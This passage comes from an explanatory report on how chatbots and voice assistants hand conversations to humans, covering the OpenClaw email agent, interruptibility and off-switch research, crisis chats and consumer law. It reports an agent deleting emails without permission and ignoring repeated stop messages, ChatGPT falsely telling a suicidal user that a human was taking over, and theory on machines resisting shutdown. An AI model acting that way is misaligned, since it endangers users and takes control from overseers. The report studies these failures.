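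These tests treat an interruption as a request for a different answer. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) describes another test in which a model should stop and then address the user's new remark, with a better score for a faster response. Dong and colleagues also count re-entering the conversation after an interruption as a success, and the commercial models did this 78% to 97% of the time. After a takeover, a model that did the same would be resuming when nobody had asked it to. A voice model could therefore do very well on these tests and still be unsuitable for a shared call.

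### Stopping when somebody else answers

*Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a takeover. It placed an assistant called Aria in 2,000 invented spoken conversations among three or four people. A spoken introduction told the model when to answer, stay silent or stop. In most conversations, somebody asked Aria a question, and about three seconds later a person answered it or told Aria not to bother. To pass, the model had to be silent two seconds after that person began speaking and stay silent until the observation period ended.

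The table shows the results for eight open models when the main request in each conversation named Aria.

| Model | Began answering within five seconds of a request | Stayed silent when it should | Stopped once a person had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 95% | 93% | 56% |
| Voila | 80% | 84% | 91% |
| Realtime-Venus-Audio | 83% | 60% | 36% |
| Moshi | 63% | 28% | 19% |
| Moshika-RL-Seamless | 88% | 48% | 6% |
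| Freeze-Omni | 1% | 82% | 6% |
| FLM-Audio | 54% | 40% | 1% |
| PersonaPlex | 76% | 4% | 1% |

MiniCPM-o was the best at choosing when to speak, yet it failed to give way to a person in 44% of cases. Voila gave way much more often, but only about 1% of its answers to requests were correct. The last column counts only cases in which the model was already answering when the person spoke, and there were 1,661 of these for MiniCPM-o but only 76 for PersonaPlex.

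A test has to continue after the model's first pause, because in 98 of Moshi's 179 failures it was silent at the two-second mark and then started speaking again. If the nurse took over a call from such a model, he might begin his explanation when it stopped, only for it to talk over him.

Ma and colleagues did not test commercial voice models, so the table can't show how well those models give way to another person. They gave written transcripts to a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked it whether Aria should respond to each request. Its answer was yes for 95% of the requests that named Aria but only 30% of those that relied on context. An operator who wants help from a silent model should address it by name. Without the name, "Can you check the booking?" might get no answer, or the patient might think the question was for her.

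### When the instruction disappears

A language model can follow an instruction to stay silent only while that instruction is in the text its software supplies. The model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software may replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out "the nurse has taken over, do not reply", the model no longer receives that instruction and may reply.

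Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described a case of this kind in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on a Mac mini at her home and could manage her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), this worked for weeks on a small test inbox before she connected the agent to her real one.

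Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. He also reproduces the exchange that followed. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there.

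The accounts differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) refers to hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

Compaction can explain why the agent stopped waiting for permission, but not why it carried on after the user told it to stop in three new messages. The software may have held those messages until the agent finished its current run of commands, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The published accounts do not establish which happened. Better training would help only if the messages had reached the model.

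According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that sending the word "stop" triggers OpenClaw's built-in stop command. If the word had to be sent on its own, none of her messages would have worked. People in a hurry rarely remember an exact command, so a takeover should use a button that works on every device where the operator can read the chat.

Tom's Hardware also mentions a memory file whose contents survive compaction. A hospital could store the takeover instruction outside the conversation and add it to the text each time the software calls the model. This would keep the instruction from being lost, though the model could still fail to follow it.

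A model might also gradually stop following an instruction that is still in the text. Some evidence suggests that models do worse as a conversation goes on. In the Aria tests, MiniCPM-o answered 49% of the earliest requests correctly and 43% of the latest, while Voila responded to 86% of the earliest and 76% of the latest. These figures measure answers rather than silence, and the conversations lasted only about 100 seconds on average, so they can't show whether a model told to keep quiet would start replying during a hospital chat that lasts all evening.

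### Learning from interruptions

Frequent takeovers could also change how a model behaves if a company trains it on its own past conversations. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside, so it should go outside. But it rains half the time, and when it rains, people shut the robot down and carry it in. Trips outside then earn only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, though nobody meant to teach it that.

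Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's behaviour. When somebody presses a button to interrupt the agent, it follows a separate interruption policy, such as standing still, with probability θ, and otherwise follows its own policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it learns in the long run. Even after many interruptions, its own policy must approach the best policy for a world in which nobody interrupts it again. θ may start below 1 to leave the agent enough chances to explore, but it must rise towards 1.

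Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to a discounted value for what comes next:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the *best* next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action the agent *actually takes*

When a person forces the next action, Q-learning still updates its estimates using the value of the best action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action instead, so it learns to assign low values to states where people interrupt it.

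An example from their proof shows the effect. With γ at 0.5, a cautious option that gives a reward of 0.9 at every step is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. A better option gives a reward of 1 at every step and is worth 2 without interruptions, but it leads to a state where an interruption forces a step with no reward. If interruptions happen there at least half the time, the better option is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa settles on the cautious one. The fix is for Sarsa to update its estimate after an interruption with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

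Suppose a hospital rewards its model for each chat the model completes, and nurses take over whenever a patient mentions insulin. A model that learned the way Sarsa does could learn to steer patients away from mentioning their medicines. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving the interrupted chats out of the training data to prevent this is likely to introduce a bias too. The model would then learn only from chats in which no nurse had needed to take over.

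The proof for Q-learning may not help much with language models. Developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes them, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes fixes this. The problem arises only when training includes takeovers. A model that the company doesn't retrain learns nothing lasting from being interrupted, but it can still send one more message after the nurse steps in.

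### When it pays a machine to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, is a theoretical study of when a machine that tries to serve a person's interests would let that person stop it. In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot is designed to maximise the value of the outcome for the person but is uncertain what that value is.

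Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| Choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The paper proves that a robot never loses by waiting for a person who always chooses correctly, because that person stops the plan only if it is bad. It also proves that the robot gains by waiting whenever it is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

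People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*

which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot instead puts the chance that its plan is good at *p*, where *p* is at least one half, waiting is better only if *e* is below 1 − *p*. In other words, the person must be wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A model that was 99% sure about the coffee would defer only to a nurse who made mistakes less than once in a hundred times. It might even be right about the coffee, and still have missed the insulin.

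In the paper's own, more forgiving model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but greater uncertainty still makes the robot more willing to wait. But sometimes the robot should not wait at all. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly found, in a related model, that when the person is not fully rational, a machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a machine able to get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

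Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that all this assumes the machine has a correct model of what people value. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which case applies and can advise the machine. But one machine in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates the disaster as +54 and rates the risky option higher in both cases. That machine is still uncertain which case applies, but nothing the person tells it can change its choice, and it has no reason to obey an order to shut down.

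The error and the disaster coincide 5% of the time. Each time they do, the loss is 50, which averages out to 2.5. The game can never yield more than 2, so no advice from the person can make the machine worth using.

Carey then considers a machine whose designers have built in a shutdown that always works. The person can recommend the safe option and then order a shutdown. Machines without the error take the safe option and earn 1, while faulty machines don't take it but shut down when told to, earning 0. The average payoff is 0.9. The person no longer needs the machine to have the right values and needs only one small part of it, the shutdown, to work.

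Chat models don't calculate payoffs like these before each message, so the game describes an incentive but can't be used to predict how often a model will talk over a nurse. Carey's argument still supports putting the stop outside the model, but it also shows that the loss returns if a faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the shutdown works. This is another reason for a takeover to cover text messages and the booking system as well as the chat window.

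## What happens in a crisis conversation?

A human operator can take over a crisis conversation only if one is available. The hospital has a nurse on duty, but many people who tell a chatbot they are thinking about suicide are using a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, where no operator is standing by. What the product does next, and what it tells the user about that step, can matter more than anything else in the conversation.

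### Four responses to a user at risk

Suppose the surgery patient writes at two in the morning that she hopes she won't wake up from the anaesthetic. She may be frightened of the operation, or suicidal. People use "escalation" to mean four different responses.

| Response | Who answers her next message in the chat | What the helper knows at first |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot shows a helpline number | The model | Nothing, until she calls and explains |
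| The chatbot connects her to a helpline | The model, while a counsellor talks to her elsewhere | Usually nothing |
| The software alerts a reviewer | The model | The reviewer can see why the software raised the alarm |
| A trained person enters the chat | The person | Everything in the chat |

Only the last is a handoff in the sense used so far, because only there does the floor pass to a person.

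*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compares what the large AI companies had documented by February 2026. Anthropic's Claude showed a crisis banner when a classifier detected suicide or self-harm. Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. xAI's Grok also shared crisis resources, though reportedly not consistently. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that brought in direct human support for these users.

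ChatGPT now offers versions of the first three responses. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, users can contact a local helpline with one click. OpenAI does not share the chat with the helpline. That protects people who would not want a stranger to read months of their messages, but it makes someone in distress explain everything again. A short summary that the user reads and chooses to send would be a reasonable compromise.

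The third response came in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative as a contact. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start talking to them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the notification, which gives the general reason but nothing from the chat. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. The announcement describes no way for a reviewer to write to the user, so the model keeps answering during the review.

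The feature also helps only people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that the feature did not work in voice mode and that ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users about it. When a colleague of the reporter opened a new account and asked about it by name, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher, told NPR that ideally everyone would be offered the feature before an emergency.

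Staffing may explain why nobody enters the chat. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Giving each of them half an hour a week with a trained person would take 15,000 full-time staff, and more to cover nights and busy periods. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, and that this would take time.

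### The notice in the Shamblin case

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate, died by suicide in Texas on 25 July 2025, after a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted more than four hours. His parents sued OpenAI that November, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, a CNN report by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, draws on nearly 70 pages of his messages from that night and on excerpts from thousands more. The quotations below come from those logs.

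In early July, Shamblin wrote about not wanting to exist. ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here", and described this human as someone trained to support him. When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said it could not, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy".

On the last night, Shamblin sent much the same farewell several times. After one of these messages, ChatGPT again promised that a human would take over. After the next, it gave him a suicide helpline number for the first time that night. At 4:11 am he sent the farewell once more, and ChatGPT returned to its earlier, affectionate tone and praised him. No human had taken over, but to Shamblin this could have looked like the model resuming after a human had stepped in.

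McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, lists the false "handoff to a human" among the ways OpenAI allegedly aided or encouraged the suicide. The parents also argue that the product was defective because safer designs, including real crisis escalation, were feasible. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by one of the organisations representing the parents, says they are the first plaintiffs to accuse the company and its chief executive of manslaughter over such a death. They filed the case in Los Angeles County, and in February 2026 the order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped it with four other suits against OpenAI for coordinated proceedings.

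OpenAI told CNN that the case was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the filings. It pointed to an update in early October 2025 meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards support. It had also expanded access to helplines, begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models and added parental controls. Trusted Contact followed in May.

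CNN's report doesn't include an explanation from OpenAI for the notice. ChatGPT said the message was automatic, but that is weak evidence because a model can be wrong about the software around it, as ChatGPT was when NPR's reporters asked about Trusted Contact. A separate safety program may have inserted the sentence, or the model may have learned to write it. Deleting the message from the software would work only in the first case. A model that had learned to write it could make the same claim in other words, so the software would have to block any claim that a person is present unless its records list one.

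### Why a false notice can be worse than none

A helpline number gives the user something to do. A notice that somebody is coming gives them a reason to wait.

Let *a* be the chance that a user contacts someone when the chatbot shows only a helpline number, and *b* the chance that they do so when it promises a person as well. Let *q* be the chance that the promised person actually arrives in time. With the promise, the user reaches somebody with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, which is better than *a* only if

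*q* > (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of users would call the number (*a*), but only 10% would still call after reading that a person was taking over (*b*). The promise then helps only if a person arrives more than 22% of the time. If nobody ever arrives, the promise cuts the user's chance of reaching someone from 30% to 10%. The argument depends on *b* being smaller than *a*, which is plausible but would be hard to test ethically. A false notice might also calm a user for a few minutes, though the benefit is likely to end when nobody comes.

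The false notice does further damage once the user finds out it is false. Shamblin had learned this in July, so he had good reason to ignore the notice on the last night, and would have had the same reason if a counsellor really had been joining. A false notice can also mislead the company. If its software counts each notice as a completed handoff, it will record a success even when the user was left alone with the model.

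As with any handoff, the software should say that a person is joining only once that person has accepted. Until then, it is both truthful and more useful to say, "I can't bring a person into this chat. If you are in the United States, you can call or text 988 now."

An interruption without a handoff can fail in a similar way. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a test in which a language model played a person in crisis and talked to a real companion chatbot. In one conversation, a content filter stopped a message at turn 18, long after the simulated user had begun describing a plan. The conversation resumed at turn 19 with the same chatbot still in charge, and the user never received a crisis resource.

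### When a person sends what a model wrote

Some crisis services have a person in every conversation, but it can be unclear whether that person or an AI wrote the messages. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) describes an experiment by Koko, a peer-support platform. Koko used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to rewrite messages to people seeking help, who had not given informed consent. The experiment caused a public outcry. Researchers also used AI to revise supporters' messages on a similar app, TalkLife.

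ChatGPT falsely told Shamblin that a person was there. Koko's users were hearing from a person, but they did not know that a model had reworded that person's messages. Koko's arrangement is suggestion mode, which is safer in principle because a supporter can reject a harmful draft. To show that it is safer in practice, a trial would need to count how often supporters corrected the model and how often they let a bad draft through. It would also need the consent of the people receiving the messages.

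Some of the Crisis Text Line volunteers Neville interviewed use ChatGPT on their own initiative to proofread replies or look up advice, and one pastes in excerpts from real conversations to get suggestions. The service's policy is that human counsellors handle every conversation. Its records could show that a counsellor sent each message without showing that a chatbot had supplied the advice.

Crisis lines also use software that scans incoming messages for words that suggest high risk and moves the people who sent them up the queue for a counsellor. A mistake makes somebody wait longer, which can be dangerous, but the software never gives them advice. A crisis line also has counsellors to connect people with, which a general-purpose chatbot does not.

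Neville cites an Australian survey in which both the public and users of the crisis service Lifeline overwhelmingly preferred to speak to a person. About half said they would be less likely to use a service if they knew it relied on automation. This gives services a motive not to disclose automation, although users who find out later may lose trust in the service altogether.

### Do models recognise when a person is needed?

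The evidence suggests that leading models usually notice an explicit crisis but often handle the next step badly.

VERA-MH is an automated test in which one language model plays a user, a chatbot responds, and another language model judges the chatbot's safety. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of six clinicians. They generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3, and three clinicians rated each one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' consensus.

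The clinicians' ratings are more informative than the agreement scores. The table shows how often the clinicians recorded four failures with a high potential for harm.

| Failure | Share of clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|
| The chatbot did not respond to signs of risk | 1.5% |
| It did not ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe | 53.3% |
| It gave no valid crisis resource open at all hours | 15.2% |
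| It did not address what might stop the user from seeking help | 11.5% |

The chatbots almost always reacted to signs of risk, but in about half of the ratings they did not ask the question that would show how serious the risk was. The surgery patient's answer to that question would show whether the patient feared the operation or wanted to die.

A chatbot that scores well on the automated test may still behave dangerously. The test caught between 77% and 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians considered most dangerous, depending on which language model served as judge. The clinicians disagreed with each other about a third of the time on whether a chatbot had guided the user properly towards human care. All the researchers and raters worked for Spring Health, a mental-health company, so an outside replication would be valuable.

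The largest test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), gave 25 models 718 conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user messages, and each conversation came with a list of things a good reply should do. When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. The figure was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

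That gap is easy to exaggerate, because when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete responses, they found that 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help, though often a generic one. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, the model had mentioned a route earlier and left it out of its final reply. The models' average scores barely rose as the danger grew, from 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm to 71.9% when the user was acting on it.

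Rein and colleagues then showed models pairs of replies, one of which met a criterion that the model had failed. The models usually picked the better reply when they were given the criterion, but usually picked the other one when they were not. When the missing step concerned practical help, 39% of the models' explanations described the omission as correct. Better recognition alone will not fix this, because the models' preferences differ from the clinicians' view of what a good reply contains. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since longer replies tended to score higher and a person in distress may not want a long one.

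Companion chatbots, which play a friend or a fictional character, seem to do worse than general-purpose assistants. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025, in which Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in trouble in 75 conversations with 25 chatbots. General-purpose assistants failed to refer the teenager to a suitable resource in about a quarter of their conversations. Companion chatbots did worse on all five measures, including recognising when a professional should take over. The researchers did not test clinicians on the same scenarios, so the study cannot show how far either kind of chatbot falls short of a person.

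Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on 300 role plays by the company Mpathic, each 10 to 15 turns long. In them, six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the signs of risk were subtle or emerged slowly.

None of these four studies measured a handoff. The users were simulated or scripted, and no one was there to receive a handoff. The studies counted a chatbot's recommendation of help as a success regardless of whether a real person would have called the number or anyone would have answered.

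The distinction matters because a user in crisis reaches a person only if several steps all succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot recognises 95% of crises and offers a helpline in 80% of those, 10% of users accept, and the helpline answers 90% of them. Then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 7%, of users in crisis reach somebody. Offering the helpline every time would raise that to only 9%, while doubling the share of users who accept would raise it to 14%. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that helplines reduce immediate risk for the people who call them, but that few people call when a number appears out of context. The benchmarks measure whether the chatbot recognises a crisis and offers a helpline, but the greatest loss may well be in how few users accept.

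### Staying until somebody answers

For the third step, clinicians use a warm handoff, in which the person helping puts the patient directly in touch with the next helper instead of giving them a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. By that standard, a chatbot that shows a number and ends the conversation provides poor care. They add that cutting somebody off in a crisis may itself be harmful.

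Many of these users also came to the chatbot because they could not face talking to a person or could not find one. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. The participants described lacking access to professionals and being afraid of burdening others. Some people avoid helplines because they fear that someone will send the police or hospitalize them against their will. If the chatbot ends the conversation, these people may not contact anyone else.

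*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people to rank six possible replies to a message about suicide. They were divided on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. Three of the replies offered resources or a handoff, and the other three continued the conversation. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the resource and handoff replies 1.30 places higher on average than the others. Among people with two or more markers of risk, the difference was only 0.07. Those most at risk therefore favored the two kinds of reply about equally, so a design that assumes they want a handoff will often be wrong.

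The case against letting a model keep talking is that the conversation itself can become dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly mention a helpline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one model fail. In 18 of them, the model did something harmful, most often agreeing with the user when it should not have. Ordinary users are not trying to break the model, so this rate is a poor guide to how often it would harm them, but a person in despair may push a conversation in the same direction without meaning to.

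Shamblin's parents want the court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide or self-harm. Their request is easy to understand after reading his last conversation, but the same rule would cut off someone who had just found the courage to mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm, possibly for the first time.

Both concerns can be met if the model stays but stops chatting freely. Once the software detects a serious risk, it could limit the model to a few tasks that clinicians have approved: asking whether the user is in immediate danger, encouraging them to be near someone they trust, offering to start a call, and telling them truthfully whether anyone has answered. The model would no longer play a character, help with a farewell or discuss anything else. The replies might feel repetitive, but this is acceptable because VERA-MH rates robotic replies as imperfect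 and unlikely to cause harm.

Silence would be a mistake in a crisis conversation that no human has taken over, although a model should stay silent once a nurse has stepped in. One product tested in *DistressBench* returned an empty reply to 34% of conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, but to fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues scored empty replies as zero because silence is not a safe default when nobody else is there.

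The restricted mode should end only once a person has answered the call, not while it is still ringing. If the call drops, the model should return to the restricted mode. If the user refuses to speak to anyone, the model should keep the number in view and ask again later. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) offers a way to check this, since it classifies each reply by whether it mainly moves the user towards outside help or continues the conversation. A reply that mentions a helpline in passing and then invites the user to say more counts as continuing the conversation.

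The hospital could go further than ChatGPT because it has staff. When the patient writes that she hopes she won't wake up, the software could alert the night nurse while the model asks her directly whether she is thinking of ending her life. Once the nurse accepts the alert, he would see her exact words, write to her under his own name and take over the conversation, and the model would stop replying. If he is with another patient, the software should call a colleague, and the model should tell her that it is still trying to reach someone.

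## What does the law require?

Most laws do not require a hospital to bring its night nurse into a crisis chat. Legislators and courts have mainly dealt with whether a user can reach a person, whether the user knows that a bot is answering, and who pays when the bot is wrong. No law or ruling described here forbids a bot from speaking again after a person has joined, nor do published accounts of a new proposal in New York City mention such a ban.

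### Offering a person

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules against customer service "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps sending people to menus or answers that don't help. According to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026), the rules would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based. They would cover systems in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, so they would include old telephone menus as well as language models.

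The rules are not in force. The department scheduled a hearing for 19 November, and Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026) gives 18 December as the last day for comments. Samuel Levine, the department's head, said the starting date would depend on how many comments arrive. Companies would then get a transition period.

Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect people to a human quickly when a chatbot can't fulfil their requests. The commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, examines the draft in more detail and describes a weaker rule, under which the city would presume a violation whenever a company's automated system gives customers no way to reach a human. It would be up to the company to rebut that presumption.

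A business is expected to let customers ask for a person in a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", which puts them in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can instead offer one of seven alternatives: the hours when staff are working, a telephone number, a live chat, a contact form, a text line, an email address, or a way to request a callback within a stated time. A furniture shop could therefore give an email address to a customer who asks for a person late at night. That is acceptable when the problem is a cracked table leg, but a patient about to inject insulin needs a faster answer.

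The draft would also make businesses count, at least once a year, how many conversations the system resolved without a transfer to a person and how many involved a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours.

The second count is a partial check on the first. Suppose 900 of a shop's 1,000 automated chats never reach an operator, but 300 of those customers gave up. If 100 of them try again within three days, the second count includes them but misses the other 200. The shop may also record a chat as resolved when the bot did the wrong thing, as AT&T's telephone system did when it thanked callers whose requests it had misunderstood.

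According to the summary on Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the proposed logs record separately whether a user reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative. They don't show whether the person then solved the problem. A chat could therefore look like a success even if the bot interrupted a minute after an operator joined.

The city bases its case for the rules partly on a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner. Customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. Those chatbots were much weaker than today's. Better language skills would not close the whole gap, though, because a disputed charge often needs somebody with the authority to reverse it.

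Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers, both consumers and business buyers, in February and March 2026. Davison (2026) reports in *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* that 87% called it essential for companies using generative AI to offer a way to reach a person, although 50% found service easier when companies used generative AI. Customers unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds. This is good evidence that people value the option, but little evidence of how long they would wait for it, because respondents didn't have to give anything up to call it essential.

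### What a right to a person costs

Business groups have objected to the cost of other AI rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote to Colorado's attorney general on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. He objected that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The letter addresses Colorado's rules on automated decisions and conversational AI, not New York's plan, but a small firm in New York could fairly raise the same concern about the cost of a staffed queue.

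Long waits may be the more serious problem. If one operator spends an average of six minutes on each conversation and seven customers an hour ask for a person, customers wait 14 minutes on average, assuming random arrivals and the usual variation in conversation length. If an easier button raises demand to nine an hour, the average wait rises to 54 minutes. Some of those waiting would have questions the bot could answer, and they would delay the people who need the operator most.

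This supports New York's alternatives and letting the bot try to help while the customer queues. It gives less support to hiding the button, because hiding it also shortens the queue by driving away people with problems only staff can solve.

### Europe's duty of quick and efficient contact

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive requires online traders to tell customers, before a sale, how to contact them, so that consumers can reach the trader "quickly" and communicate "efficiently". The directive does not apply to healthcare, so the surgery patient could not rely on it.

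The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this duty in 2019, in a case that began when a German consumer federation sued Amazon for not displaying a telephone number. *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, by the software company Unless, explains that the Court held that traders did not need to provide a number in all circumstances. They could offer other channels instead, including online chat and call-back, provided that customers could find them, understand them and use them to communicate quickly and efficiently.

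Unless describes this as a ruling that a chatbot can satisfy the duty. That is an inference, because the Court named online chat, not chatbots, but it is reasonable if the chatbot can settle the matter, since the test concerns what the customer can achieve. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, also noted that Amazon's automated call-back was more efficient than a call centre, but that system still connected the customer to a person.

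The EU later changed the provision. Since May 2022, traders have had to give both a telephone number and an email address, which removes much of the freedom that Amazon won. The directive still doesn't require a person to answer the telephone.

*Unless* also reports that the European Commission's own review found no general right to demand a person. Financial services are an exception. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial contracts made at a distance have let consumers ask for human intervention when a trader uses online tools such as a chatbot. The Commission may address the gap in other sectors in its planned Digital Fairness Act, which it had not published by mid-October 2026.

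### Saying who is speaking

New York's proposal would make it a deceptive trade practice to use an automated customer service system without clearly telling people at the start that they are not dealing with a human, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Several other states have passed chatbot disclosure laws, but Sundaram found that few if any focus on customer service.

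Article 50 of the EU's AI Act already covers ordinary support bots. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that users are told by their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. As enacted, it excludes bots used only for customer service. A company must disclose that its companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The company could breach this duty if a false notice like the one Zane Shamblin received convinced a user that a person was now writing.

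SB 243 also requires a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis service. A helpline number can meet that requirement without a person joining the chat.

In a shared conversation, a notice at the start is not enough. The surgery patient might read at nine o'clock that she is talking to an AI assistant, and at ten the nurse takes over. If the model resumes at eleven under the hospital's name, she will probably think the nurse is still writing. The hospital could argue that it gave the notice at the first interaction, as Article 50 requires. A court might reply that she was no longer informed, but the article does not explicitly require the hospital to announce each change of speaker.

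SB 243 comes closest to requiring repeated notice. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is AI and that they should take a break. Reminders three hours apart are far too infrequent to show who wrote a particular message.

Suggestion mode is harder to classify. If the nurse sends a draft from the model, he is the one interacting with the patient, so Article 50 probably doesn't require a notice. Under New York's draft, the answer could depend on whether a person who glances at each message for four seconds before approving it is doing a substantial part of the communicating.

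### Letting a person intervene

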